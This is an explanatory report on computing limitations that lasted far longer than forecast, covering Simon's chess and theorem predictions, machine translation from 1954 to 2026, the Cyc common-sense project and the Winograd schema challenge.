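# Computing limitations that were predicted to vanish quickly and lasted for decades

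## What counts as a computing limitation that outlasted its predicted end

Since the 1950s, researchers, executives and officials have predicted when computers would translate well, understand speech, drive a car or keep junk mail out of an inbox. Many of these abilities took far longer to arrive than predicted, and some are still missing in December 2026. Other limitations that experts expected to last ended within a few years. The same forecast can look slightly off or badly wrong depending on what counts as the end of a limitation, so comparing these cases requires a clear definition.

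In this report, a *limitation* is a specific task that computers do badly or unreliably. The absence of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do more or less everything a person can, is too broad to count. A *dated claim* is a public statement, traceable to a speaker and an occasion, that a limitation will be gone by a stated year or within a stated time. The *promised time* is the number of years between the claim and its deadline. The *overrun ratio* is the number of years the limitation lasted after the claim, divided by the promised time. If someone promises a result in ten years and it takes thirty, the ratio is 3.

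In the definition of a dated claim, "gone" is hard to define because it can refer to any of three stages. At the *demonstration stage*, a system works on examples its makers chose. At the *test stage*, it performs as well as people on a published test that its makers did not build it around. At the *ordinary-use stage*, the public can depend on it without an expert present. Decades can pass between one stage and the next, and forecasters seldom say which one they mean.

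### Simon's forecasts and the chess championship

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a banquet address, written with Allen Newell, at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

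The address also set out the evidence for this optimism, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length. One program had learned to tell two printed characters apart. Another found proofs in logic. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors, and other machines played decent checkers or rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that one competent judge had found interesting. Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples. Nearly all of them were demonstrations, and the forecasts assumed that going from there to the world chess championship would take about ten years.

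The psychology forecast can't be used to measure a computing limitation because it concerns what psychologists would write. The music forecast concerns something computers did badly, but it doesn't define success. Simon did not say which critics had to accept the music, or how many, and on a generous reading the ILLIAC had already fulfilled the forecast.

Chess is a much clearer case. The deadline fell in November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the address, so the overrun ratio is 4. Deep Blue never held the title, and Simon had made an exception for rules that kept computers out, but in 1967 computers played too weakly to win the championship even if the rules had let them compete. The demonstration and test stages were four decades apart, and Conversable Economist points out that the machine that finally won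 was vastly more powerful than anything Simon had to work with. Ordinary use followed in the 2000s, when programs for home computers overtook the best players.

### When did a computer prove an important new theorem?

The theorem forecast has no such agreed date, but it does have a deadline. A prediction without a deadline can never be late, such as the one in Fortune (1958) that a computer would "someday" discover and prove a brand-new theorem.

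By the time of the address, Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it, and most of the failures came when it ran out of time or memory. *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, a survey by Colton from the early 2000s that set out to test the forecast, reports that the program found a more elegant proof of one theorem than the book's, and that a journal turned down the resulting article because the program was a co-author. However, this was a demonstration, because all 52 theorems were old and the program's makers had picked the book.

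The earliest candidate for a real success is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that touching regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976, and the full version was published in 1977, according to Theorem of the Day, a website that catalogues well-known theorems. The theorem was important and the proof was new. But Appel and Haken devised the argument themselves, and used about 1,200 hours of computing time to check some 1,500 map configurations, far too many to check by hand. If it is enough that the computer did an indispensable share of the work, Simon's prediction came true nine years late.

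The Robbins conjecture, proved in 1996, is nearly the reverse case, because a computer found the proof. The conjecture says that a short list of algebraic rules always yields a Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, and it had gone unproved for more than sixty years. EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found the proof in a search of about eight days. Steve Winker had earlier identified two simpler conditions, either of which would settle the matter, and EQP proved the second. Most mathematicians probably would not call the result important in the way that the four-colour theorem is.

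Colton accepted neither case. He took "discovered" to mean that the machine comes up with the statement as well as the proof, and concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians regarded as important. He offered several reasons for the delay. Simon complained to him that the field had largely abandoned heuristics (rules of thumb about where to look) for exhaustive methods, which must find a proof eventually but have too many possibilities to search when the proof is hard. Researchers had also put far less work into programs that suggest conjectures than into programs that prove them. And few mathematicians used theorem provers at all. Even one who did, Padmanabhan, never ran the program himself, a sign that the technology had not reached the ordinary-use stage. He obtained many new results from Otter, another of McCune's programs, by sending his theorems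 to McCune, who tuned the settings and emailed the proofs back.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution showed that they can. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the count of prime numbers follows its standard estimate. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. As recently as August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem.

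The Riemann proof was first written as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Within a week, a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that the short version also passed every check.

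Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A digest of reactions by Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert steering with OpenAI's release in October of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. A reader who counts only results produced without a mathematician's guidance will therefore also date the end of the limitation to 2026.

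De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, an essay on the Navier–Stokes result, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which mathematicians can grasp and build on, and hold that a real solution needs both. The Riemann proof does not yet meet that standard. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least digested of three AI-assisted proofs announced on the same day. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking statements, none of which the guide proves outright. But the stricter standard does not change the year the limitation ended, because human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker bound of the same kind by October, as described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What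 Happens Now?* (2026).

| What the forecast has to mean | Case | Years after the address | Overrun ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computer does an indispensable part of the work | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 19 | 1.9 |
| A program finds the proof of an open conjecture | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 39 | 3.9 |
| AI supplies ideas as well as calculation for a leading problem | Navier–Stokes and Riemann, 2026 | 69 | 6.9 |
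| The same, and experts can follow the proof | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 69 | 6.9 |
| The machine also thinks of the statement | None of these | At least 69 | At least 6.9 |

The last row is a *censored case* because the limitation has not ended, so only its minimum duration is known. Someone may well point to a lesser theorem that a program both stated and proved, and the dispute would then be about whether it was important. Requiring a program to do both is probably too strict, since in the same address Simon used "discover" for what the Logic Theorist did, which was to find proofs of theorems that people had given it. But he also used the words "important" and "new", which count against the Logic Theorist and, less decisively, against the Robbins result. The fairest end date seems to be 2026, though 1996 is defensible.

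Theorem proving has still not clearly reached ordinary use. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, and for the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had done that carefully in advance. When a proof comes in both English and Lean, the check covers only the Lean version. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof do not correspond, so a layperson would be mistaken to trust the English version because the Lean version had passed the check.

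### Why each claim needs its source

Small errors in retelling a forecast can change what counts as fulfilling it or when it was due. Colton omits the word "new" when quoting the theorem forecast, so a fresh proof of a famous old result might qualify. A contemporary whose recollection appears in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* gets both the year and the occasion of the chess forecast wrong, placing it in a 1956 inaugural address by the president of the operations research society. He also says he laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess, and his laughter was justified.

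Other quotations are less reliable. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the originals of many early AI forecasts and read them in context. One of the most repeated comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach, who quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time and decades later called the quotation made up. Problems with the article give good reason to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described the robot hurrying from office to office, but a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach said nobody had demonstrated anything for him.

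Minsky's denial removes the three-to-eight-year deadline, so an overrun ratio calculated from it would be worthless. He was still not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and Muehlhauser warns that Minsky's later account of his own views may not be accurate.

Simon's other famous line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about which jobs would go to machines, and it predicts that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as rough manual labour, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. The context makes the forecast about working life milder, but it softens the claim about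 capability less, because comparative advantage depends on relative cost, and people can have one in some kinds of work even if machines can do all of them.

### One weakness or general intelligence

Both disputed quotations concern machines of general ability. Forecasts of such machines were common and need separate treatment. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence in a machine within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later. So the hype was never universal, even leaving aside outright critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

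Chess shows why forecasts about a single task should be kept separate from forecasts about general intelligence. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect, so they treated a forecast about chess as a forecast about every task. Deep Blue then won at chess but could do nothing else. Measuring Simon's chess forecast against the arrival of general intelligence would therefore badly misstate how late it was. A late date for human-level AI also doesn't indicate how long any particular weakness will last.

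The following sections cover specific weaknesses, most of them well known, whose later history is well documented. For each one, a prominent person or institution either gave a date for its end or declared that no end was near. Famous failures alone cannot give a *base rate*, the share of all such forecasts that missed, because people retell the spectacular misses and forget the forecasts that came true.

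## Machine translation and the need for knowledge of the world

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed English versions almost at once. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings). Its makers had chosen just over sixty sentences in advance, mostly about organic chemistry. Hutchins (2004) wrote in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the demonstration was probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had.

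Léon Dostert, the head of Georgetown's language institute, told the *Christian Science Monitor* that "five, perhaps three, years hence", electronic translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". That meant January 1959 at the latest. The *New York Herald Tribune* carried bolder predictions that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and that the machine would eventually work out what "taxi" and "apron" mean in a sentence about a woman who taxis her plane and then goes home to do housework. Hutchins does not know whether the words were Dostert's.

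### How the six rules handled one sentence

One of the journalists' favourite sentences was *vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The machine printed "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." To translate it, the program looked up each stem and ending in a dictionary that listed one or two English equivalents and code numbers that determined which rule applied.

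The first word had only one equivalent, "magnitude", so the program copied it. The stem *ugl-* had two, "coal" and "angle". Its code triggered a rule that chose the first equivalent if the next dictionary entry had code 221 and the second if it had code 222. The next entry was the ending *-a*, which had code 222, so the program chose "angle".

The ending *-a* also stood for "of". Another rule moved this "of" in front of the noun unless code 23 appeared just before it, so "angle of" became "of angle". The same rule produced "by the relation", "of length" and "of arc". In the last phrase, the preposition *k* already supplied "to" and carried code 23, so the program left the ending of *radyiusu* untranslated. The program needed no grammar rules for the verb, because the dictionary held "is determined" as a single entry.

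Russian has separate words for coal and angle, *ugol'* and *ugol*, with different endings. The program created an ambiguity by cutting both words down to the same stem, then used the endings to resolve it. Its choice between the two meanings impressed reporters, but making that choice required no knowledge of coal or angles.

### Why more words and rules did not help

Paul Garvin, who wrote the linguistic rules, later admitted that they were narrow. A rule could use only neighbouring items as context, choose between two equivalents and swap two adjacent words. The sample contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

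With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. But a new pattern might need a rule that looked further along the sentence, and each extra meaning of a word needed another test to distinguish it. The codes recorded what worked for particular sentences and did not identify nouns, verbs or clauses, so there was no general grammar to extend. Georgetown received a government grant in 1956 and assembled more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

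Even so, the field grew quickly. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel estimated that the equivalent of about three people had worked on machine translation full-time in 1952, on about $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958 there were 200 to 250, and that year's spending came to about $3 million. Bar-Hillel had been one of the first few, and he thought that quick early progress had misled his colleagues because they had solved only the easy problems.

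### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel set out his main argument in an appendix to that survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." Any competent reader knows that this is a playpen and not a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work that out. His reasoning has five premises:

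1. A translator has to decide which pen is meant, because hardly any language is likely to have one word for both.
2. The surrounding words do not settle it for a machine. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that enough words on either side would fix the meaning of an ambiguous word. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers.
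3. Readers settle it by knowing the usual sizes of things. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.
4. Computers lack this knowledge and nobody can give it to them. They would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical", because people know endlessly many facts by inference. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven.
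5. Such sentences occur at least occasionally in the texts people want translated.

He concluded that a machine could not match a qualified translator unless a person corrected its output. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, but a few would be enough to support his conclusion.

Later systems disproved the fourth premise by acquiring a great deal of knowledge about the world from training on text. Nobody had to write that knowledge down fact by fact, as the Cyc project had tried to do. Current language models translate the passage about the pen correctly. This is weak evidence, because the example is famous and their training text discusses it, but they also handle many similar sentences that nobody has written about. The second premise holds up better, because the words around "pen" are still not enough without background knowledge.

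In his main survey, Bar-Hillel doubted that machines unable to learn would ever translate well consistently, which left some room for machines that can learn. But in the same survey he said he had an almost complete demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts, although he allowed that a radical change of approach might get the field out of its impasse. That change came from statistics, and he had warned researchers not to expect too much from them.

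### What the ALPAC committee measured

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, known as ALPAC, to advise the three US agencies that funded machine translation. The committee reported its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966). It relied partly on a test in which people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's system, and the same output after a person had corrected it. The table gives the readers' results relative to the human translation.

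| | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% lower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% lower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% lower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% lower | 23% lower |

The committee also printed samples of raw output. One system gave several translations of a word and left the reader to choose, so it described short orbital flights as "safe/not dangerous/secure". The Air Force's system produced "cages of different fabrics" where the correct translation of the Russian article on space biology was "cells of different tissues". Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric", so the error was an example of Bar-Hillel's problem in a real scientific text.

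Correcting machine translations used up most of the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government service that used freelancers, charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better work. There was also no shortage of translators, since the service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Over ten years the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research, more than it spent on translation in a year. The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

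Hutchins objects that the committee compared the clean sentences of 1954 with the clumsier output of later systems, even though the 1954 demonstration had been a showcase. The objection is only partly fair, because the committee described the 1954 sentences as simple or selected text and called them deceptively encouraging, and its figures on readers and costs do not depend on those sentences.

The committee wanted less money for short-term translation projects and $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on language and computers. But US government funding for machine translation nearly stopped for more than a decade, and in 1968 the field's professional association dropped "machine translation" from its name. A few developers carried on, and from 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins from English into French. It succeeded because the bulletins used a small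 vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, the same conditions that had made the 1954 demonstration look so good.

### Learning from translated text

In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped writing translation rules. Brown and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

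P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first term is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, which the program estimated from how often short sequences of words occur. The second is the probability that *e* would be translated into French as *f*. To estimate it, the program began by treating every word in an English sentence as equally likely to match every word in the paired French sentence. Certain words often appeared together across many sentence pairs, so the program raised the probability of those matches, recalculated all the others, and repeated the process until the probabilities stopped changing much.

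Statistical systems did not need a handwritten code for each stem and ending, and more translated text usually improved their estimates. In the 2000s, researchers extended the method from single words to phrases, and Google Translate launched with a statistical system in 2006. However, these systems considered only a few neighbouring words, so they usually gave "pen" its most common meaning. Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 that choosing the most frequent translation would produce smooth text whose mistakes were hard to notice.

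Neural translation became the dominant method in the mid-2010s, replacing the tables of words and phrases with a single network. The network turns each source word into a list of numbers and adjusts it according to the other words in the sentence, so "pen" gets different numbers next to "toy" than next to "ink". It then produces the translation one word at a time, using both the source words and the words it has already produced. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the source words that matter most for the next choice. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with a human translation and slightly changes the network's internal settings to make the human's next word more probable.

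*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that the neural system made 60 per cent fewer errors than Google's phrase-based system on simple, isolated sentences. Later, large language models were trained mostly on untranslated text, so their knowledge of the world no longer depended on the supply of translations. They can also process a whole document at once.

### The dispute over human parity

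In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had matched human translators on Chinese news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) compared Microsoft's systems with a newly commissioned professional translation of about 2,000 sentences from a public test set. Bilingual raters scored individual sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the original. The best system averaged 69.0 and the new human translation 68.5. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference in scores, so this result counted as parity.

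In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators whether Microsoft's system or a human translator had better expressed the meaning of a Chinese text. When the translators saw single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50 per cent of cases and the human in 41 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human in 52 per cent of cases and the machine in 37 per cent. Many errors are noticeable only across sentences. In one article, the system gave the same mobile service three different English names, each acceptable on its own.

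Toral and colleagues (2018) pointed out another weakness of the test set in *Attaining the Unattainable?*. About half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, and such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. Microsoft's result was valid, but it covered isolated sentences from a fairly easy test.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has since made its tests harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers used whole documents originally written in the source language and, for several kinds of text, chose difficult ones. Annotators, many of them professional translators, marked errors and, for most language pairs, gave each passage a score out of 100. The human translation was in the top group for only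 six of the 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine scored significantly higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 15.

Scores this close should be treated with some caution. Annotators often disagreed. For English to Chinese, the correlation between them was only 0.23, where 1 would be full agreement. Literary texts scored highest, although Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature. But for translation from English, the literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. Scoring a translation by marking its errors may also miss a flat style or a lost authorial voice.

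Results were mixed for languages with little text online. The best system averaged 94.5 for Bhojpuri, which is closely related to Hindi, but only 11.5 for Maasai. The Maasai annotators agreed with one another even less than the Chinese annotators did, and scores are not strictly comparable across languages, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Automatic scores suggest that the gap between larger and lower-resource languages narrowed in 2026. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares Tencent's translation models with others on 64 lower-resource languages. When translating to or from English, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1, almost the same as on 31 mostly larger languages. But the test sentences have been public since 2022, so some models may have trained on them. Language models also judged the translations, and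 the system with the highest average score was a version of one of the judges. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new tests in Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, but Tencent left those three languages out of its comparison.

Automatic judges also make it harder to compare machine translation with human translation. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the entries for each language pair. Machine translations that a person had post-edited had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may give better ranks to polished text or to text that began as machine output. Kim, Park and Kim leave that question to human evaluation.

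Errors also remain common in practical work. Tencent checked its previous model on 5,000 real-world samples and found at least one accuracy problem in 56 per cent of the outputs, and something left out or added in 21 per cent. The new model cut the share of outputs with mistranslations by 43 per cent. If "mistranslations" covers the same errors as "accuracy problems", nearly a third of outputs would still contain one. These are small models built to run cheaply, and the strongest models probably make fewer mistakes. But the errors are the kind Bar-Hillel feared, because they sit in fluent text, and a reader who doesn't know the source language has little chance of noticing that a sentence is missing. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical text.

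### When the limitation ended

For the test stage, 2018 is a defensible end date if translating isolated news sentences is enough. That is 64 years after Dostert's forecast, an overrun ratio of 12.8 using the longer of his two deadlines, five years. Whole documents are a better standard because they are what people usually need translated. By that standard, the limitation had ended by 2025 for most of the major languages that WMT tested, 71 years after the forecast, for a ratio of 14.2. Dostert might have accepted less, since he spoke only of "important functional areas". Météo covered one such area in 1977, for a ratio of 4.6, but Dostert had also promised several languages.

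When machine translation became good enough for ordinary use depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People could rely on free online translators for everyday reading between major languages from about 2016, when neural systems replaced statistical ones. Machines had not yet matched professionals on any serious test, but someone reading a foreign news site or a hotel review can tolerate a few errors. For contracts, medical instructions and other texts where one wrong sentence can do serious harm, someone who knows both languages still has to check the result. For these texts, the limitation is a censored case, meaning it has not yet ended, at 72 years and a ratio of at least 14.4.

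## Common sense, first written by hand and then learned from text

Bar-Hillel used the toy box and the pen to argue that translation depends on common sense, the things everybody knows and nobody bothers to write down. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a program with common sense at a symposium in England in November 1958. In the published version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), he wrote that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows.

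A program needs everyday knowledge and the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it. People draw such conclusions all the time without noticing. If Mary fills a kettle, waits for the whistle and then fills her cup, readers assume the water in the cup is hot. People also know that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two lumps, but sawing a table in half doesn't make two tables. Both examples come from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), which adds that Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a translator who didn't infer that Mary's water was hot would choose the wrong word.

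McCarthy called his program the advice taker because people would improve it by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. His example was a man at his desk at home who has to get to the airport. Given that the car is at home, that the man can walk anywhere at home, and that he can drive anywhere in the county, the program should conclude that he needs to walk to the car and drive to the airport. Bar-Hillel, who was at the symposium, said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas, and objected that the man might as well call a taxi. McCarthy set no deadline, and warned that programs that learn from experience as well as people do were further off than his audience might realise.

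### Lenat's schedule for Cyc

Douglas Lenat set the deadlines. He left Stanford in 1984 to start a project called Cyc with Mary Shepherd at MCC, an industry research consortium in Austin, Texas. His earlier programs had made discoveries for a while and then stopped. He concluded that learners pick up things close to what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing will hardly learn at all. He planned to have people enter enough everyday knowledge by hand that the program could learn the rest by reading.

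The first published plan, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), estimated the work from a one-volume desk encyclopedia with about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. Entering them at a paragraph a day would take about 150 person-years, and the team hoped to enter most of them in roughly a decade.

The articles themselves were easier to enter than the unstated ideas readers needed to understand them. An article on coke, the fuel, doesn't explain why anyone would make it from coal, because readers assume that the product is worth more than the ingredients. In the autumn of 1985, an average article required dozens of new entries for unstated ideas like this one. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles, and much of the schedule depended on that guess.

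In 1986 Lenat gave a larger estimate for the whole project, at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported half a million entries and expected a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He predicted that at roughly that point it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title was "September 1, 1994", exactly ten years after the project began. In *CYC*, a midterm report, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued that the work might be finished within five years.

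| Date of estimate | What Lenat expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | About 150 person-years to enter a desk encyclopedia, within roughly a decade | About 100 person-years spent by 1995, mostly on unstated everyday knowledge |
| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years | About 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years over 40 years |
| 1989 | About 50 million entries by the end of 1994, then learning mostly from texts | About a million handwritten statements in 1995, and learning from texts still to come |
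| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007 | About 30 million statements by the 2020s |

Liu's obituary of the Cyc project, *Cyc*, puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever became generally intelligent.

The counts of entries are not strictly comparable, because the team moved Cyc to a new logical language along the way. Lenat also argued in 1995 that the number of statements was a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one general statement that occupations have little to do with each other replaced roughly a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A shortfall in entries could therefore partly reflect more efficient encoding. But Cyc missed the date for learning from text however the statements are counted. In the same article, with the date already past, Lenat wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition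 point". He also wrote that he and Shepherd had started out knowing they had little chance of success, though his 1989 article had not sounded that doubtful.

Cyc eventually found paying customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. The rule that office neighbours know each other is the kind Lenat's staff had spent decades writing down. Cyc was now a useful product for specialists, but it was still far from a machine that educates itself by reading.

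### Napoleon, Wellington and the barber

The 1985 plan includes an example that helps explain why the work took so long. "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Anyone who reads these two sentences understands that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, although neither sentence says so. For a program to reach the same conclusion, it needs something like the following rules:

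1. People react to an event only if they are aware of it and have some interest in it.
2. To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear about it. So Wellington was alive after Napoleon died.
3. Nobody can be in two places at once. Wellington was not on St Helena, so he must have heard the news from someone.
4. News about famous people travels widely, and a death counts as news.
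5. It is especially likely to reach other important people who had a close relationship with the dead person. Enemies count as close.

If Napoleon's barber had died that day instead, nobody would expect Wellington to hear of it. A program with only a general rule that news of deaths travels would get this wrong, so the rule has to take fame into account. Lenat and colleagues explained why fame matters by describing a chain of people who pass the news along because listeners are curious and tellers want to seem important. To represent those motives, the team drew up a tree of human goals, with survival and emotional well-being near the top. Cyc would also need an explanation of why a man might grieve for his enemy.

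Even simple facts had exceptions. People can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, but during heart surgery they can see the heart, and in total darkness they can't see either. Cyc's builders therefore stored each statement in one or more contexts, such as one that assumes healthy people and adequate light, and treated it as true unless something overrode it. At first they also gave every statement a numerical degree of certainty. They dropped the numbers because nobody knew whether a figure should be 0.99982 or something slightly different, and with dozens of people inventing figures, the comparisons became unmanageable. Cyc then recorded only that one statement was less likely than another, and weighed the arguments for and against each conclusion.

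If the 1985 guess was right, each addition would become easier as the stock of entries grew, and in 1989 Lenat reported that this was happening. But the cost per statement stayed at roughly five dollars from 1990 to 2010, which suggests that the team spent whatever it saved by reusing old entries on new exceptions and contexts.

### A test that was supposed to be hard to cheat

Lenat had expected learning from text to come after the handwritten foundation. In 1995 he supported this view with a pair of sentences. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Lenat maintained that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, but that anyone who knew a little about police and demonstrators could answer them easily.

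The pair is a variant of one that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, which he, Davis and Morgenstern described more fully in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Levesque wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation and can do well by joking and changing the subject. A Winograd question has one right answer, so a program gains nothing by evading it. Because the two sentences differ by only a word or phrase, a program that always picks the nearer noun, or the noun that occurs more often with "violence", will get one right and the other wrong, and so score 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

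For a few years the test looked as hard as Levesque had hoped. At the first contest, in New York in July 2016, the organisers offered $25,000 to a program that could reach 90 per cent. The opening round had 60 pronoun questions, most of them not in matched pairs. The best program scored 58 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for guessing and about 91 per cent for people. The second round, which would have used true Winograd pairs, didn't take place because no program qualified.

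In February 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word in web pages, scored 71 per cent on the standard set of 273 Winograd questions. To answer a question, the researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used the model to calculate how probable the rest of the sentence was. If "feared violence" is more probable after "the police" than after "the demonstrators", the model's answer is the police. By the end of the year another model, RoBERTa, reached 90 per cent after extra training on thousands of similar problems.

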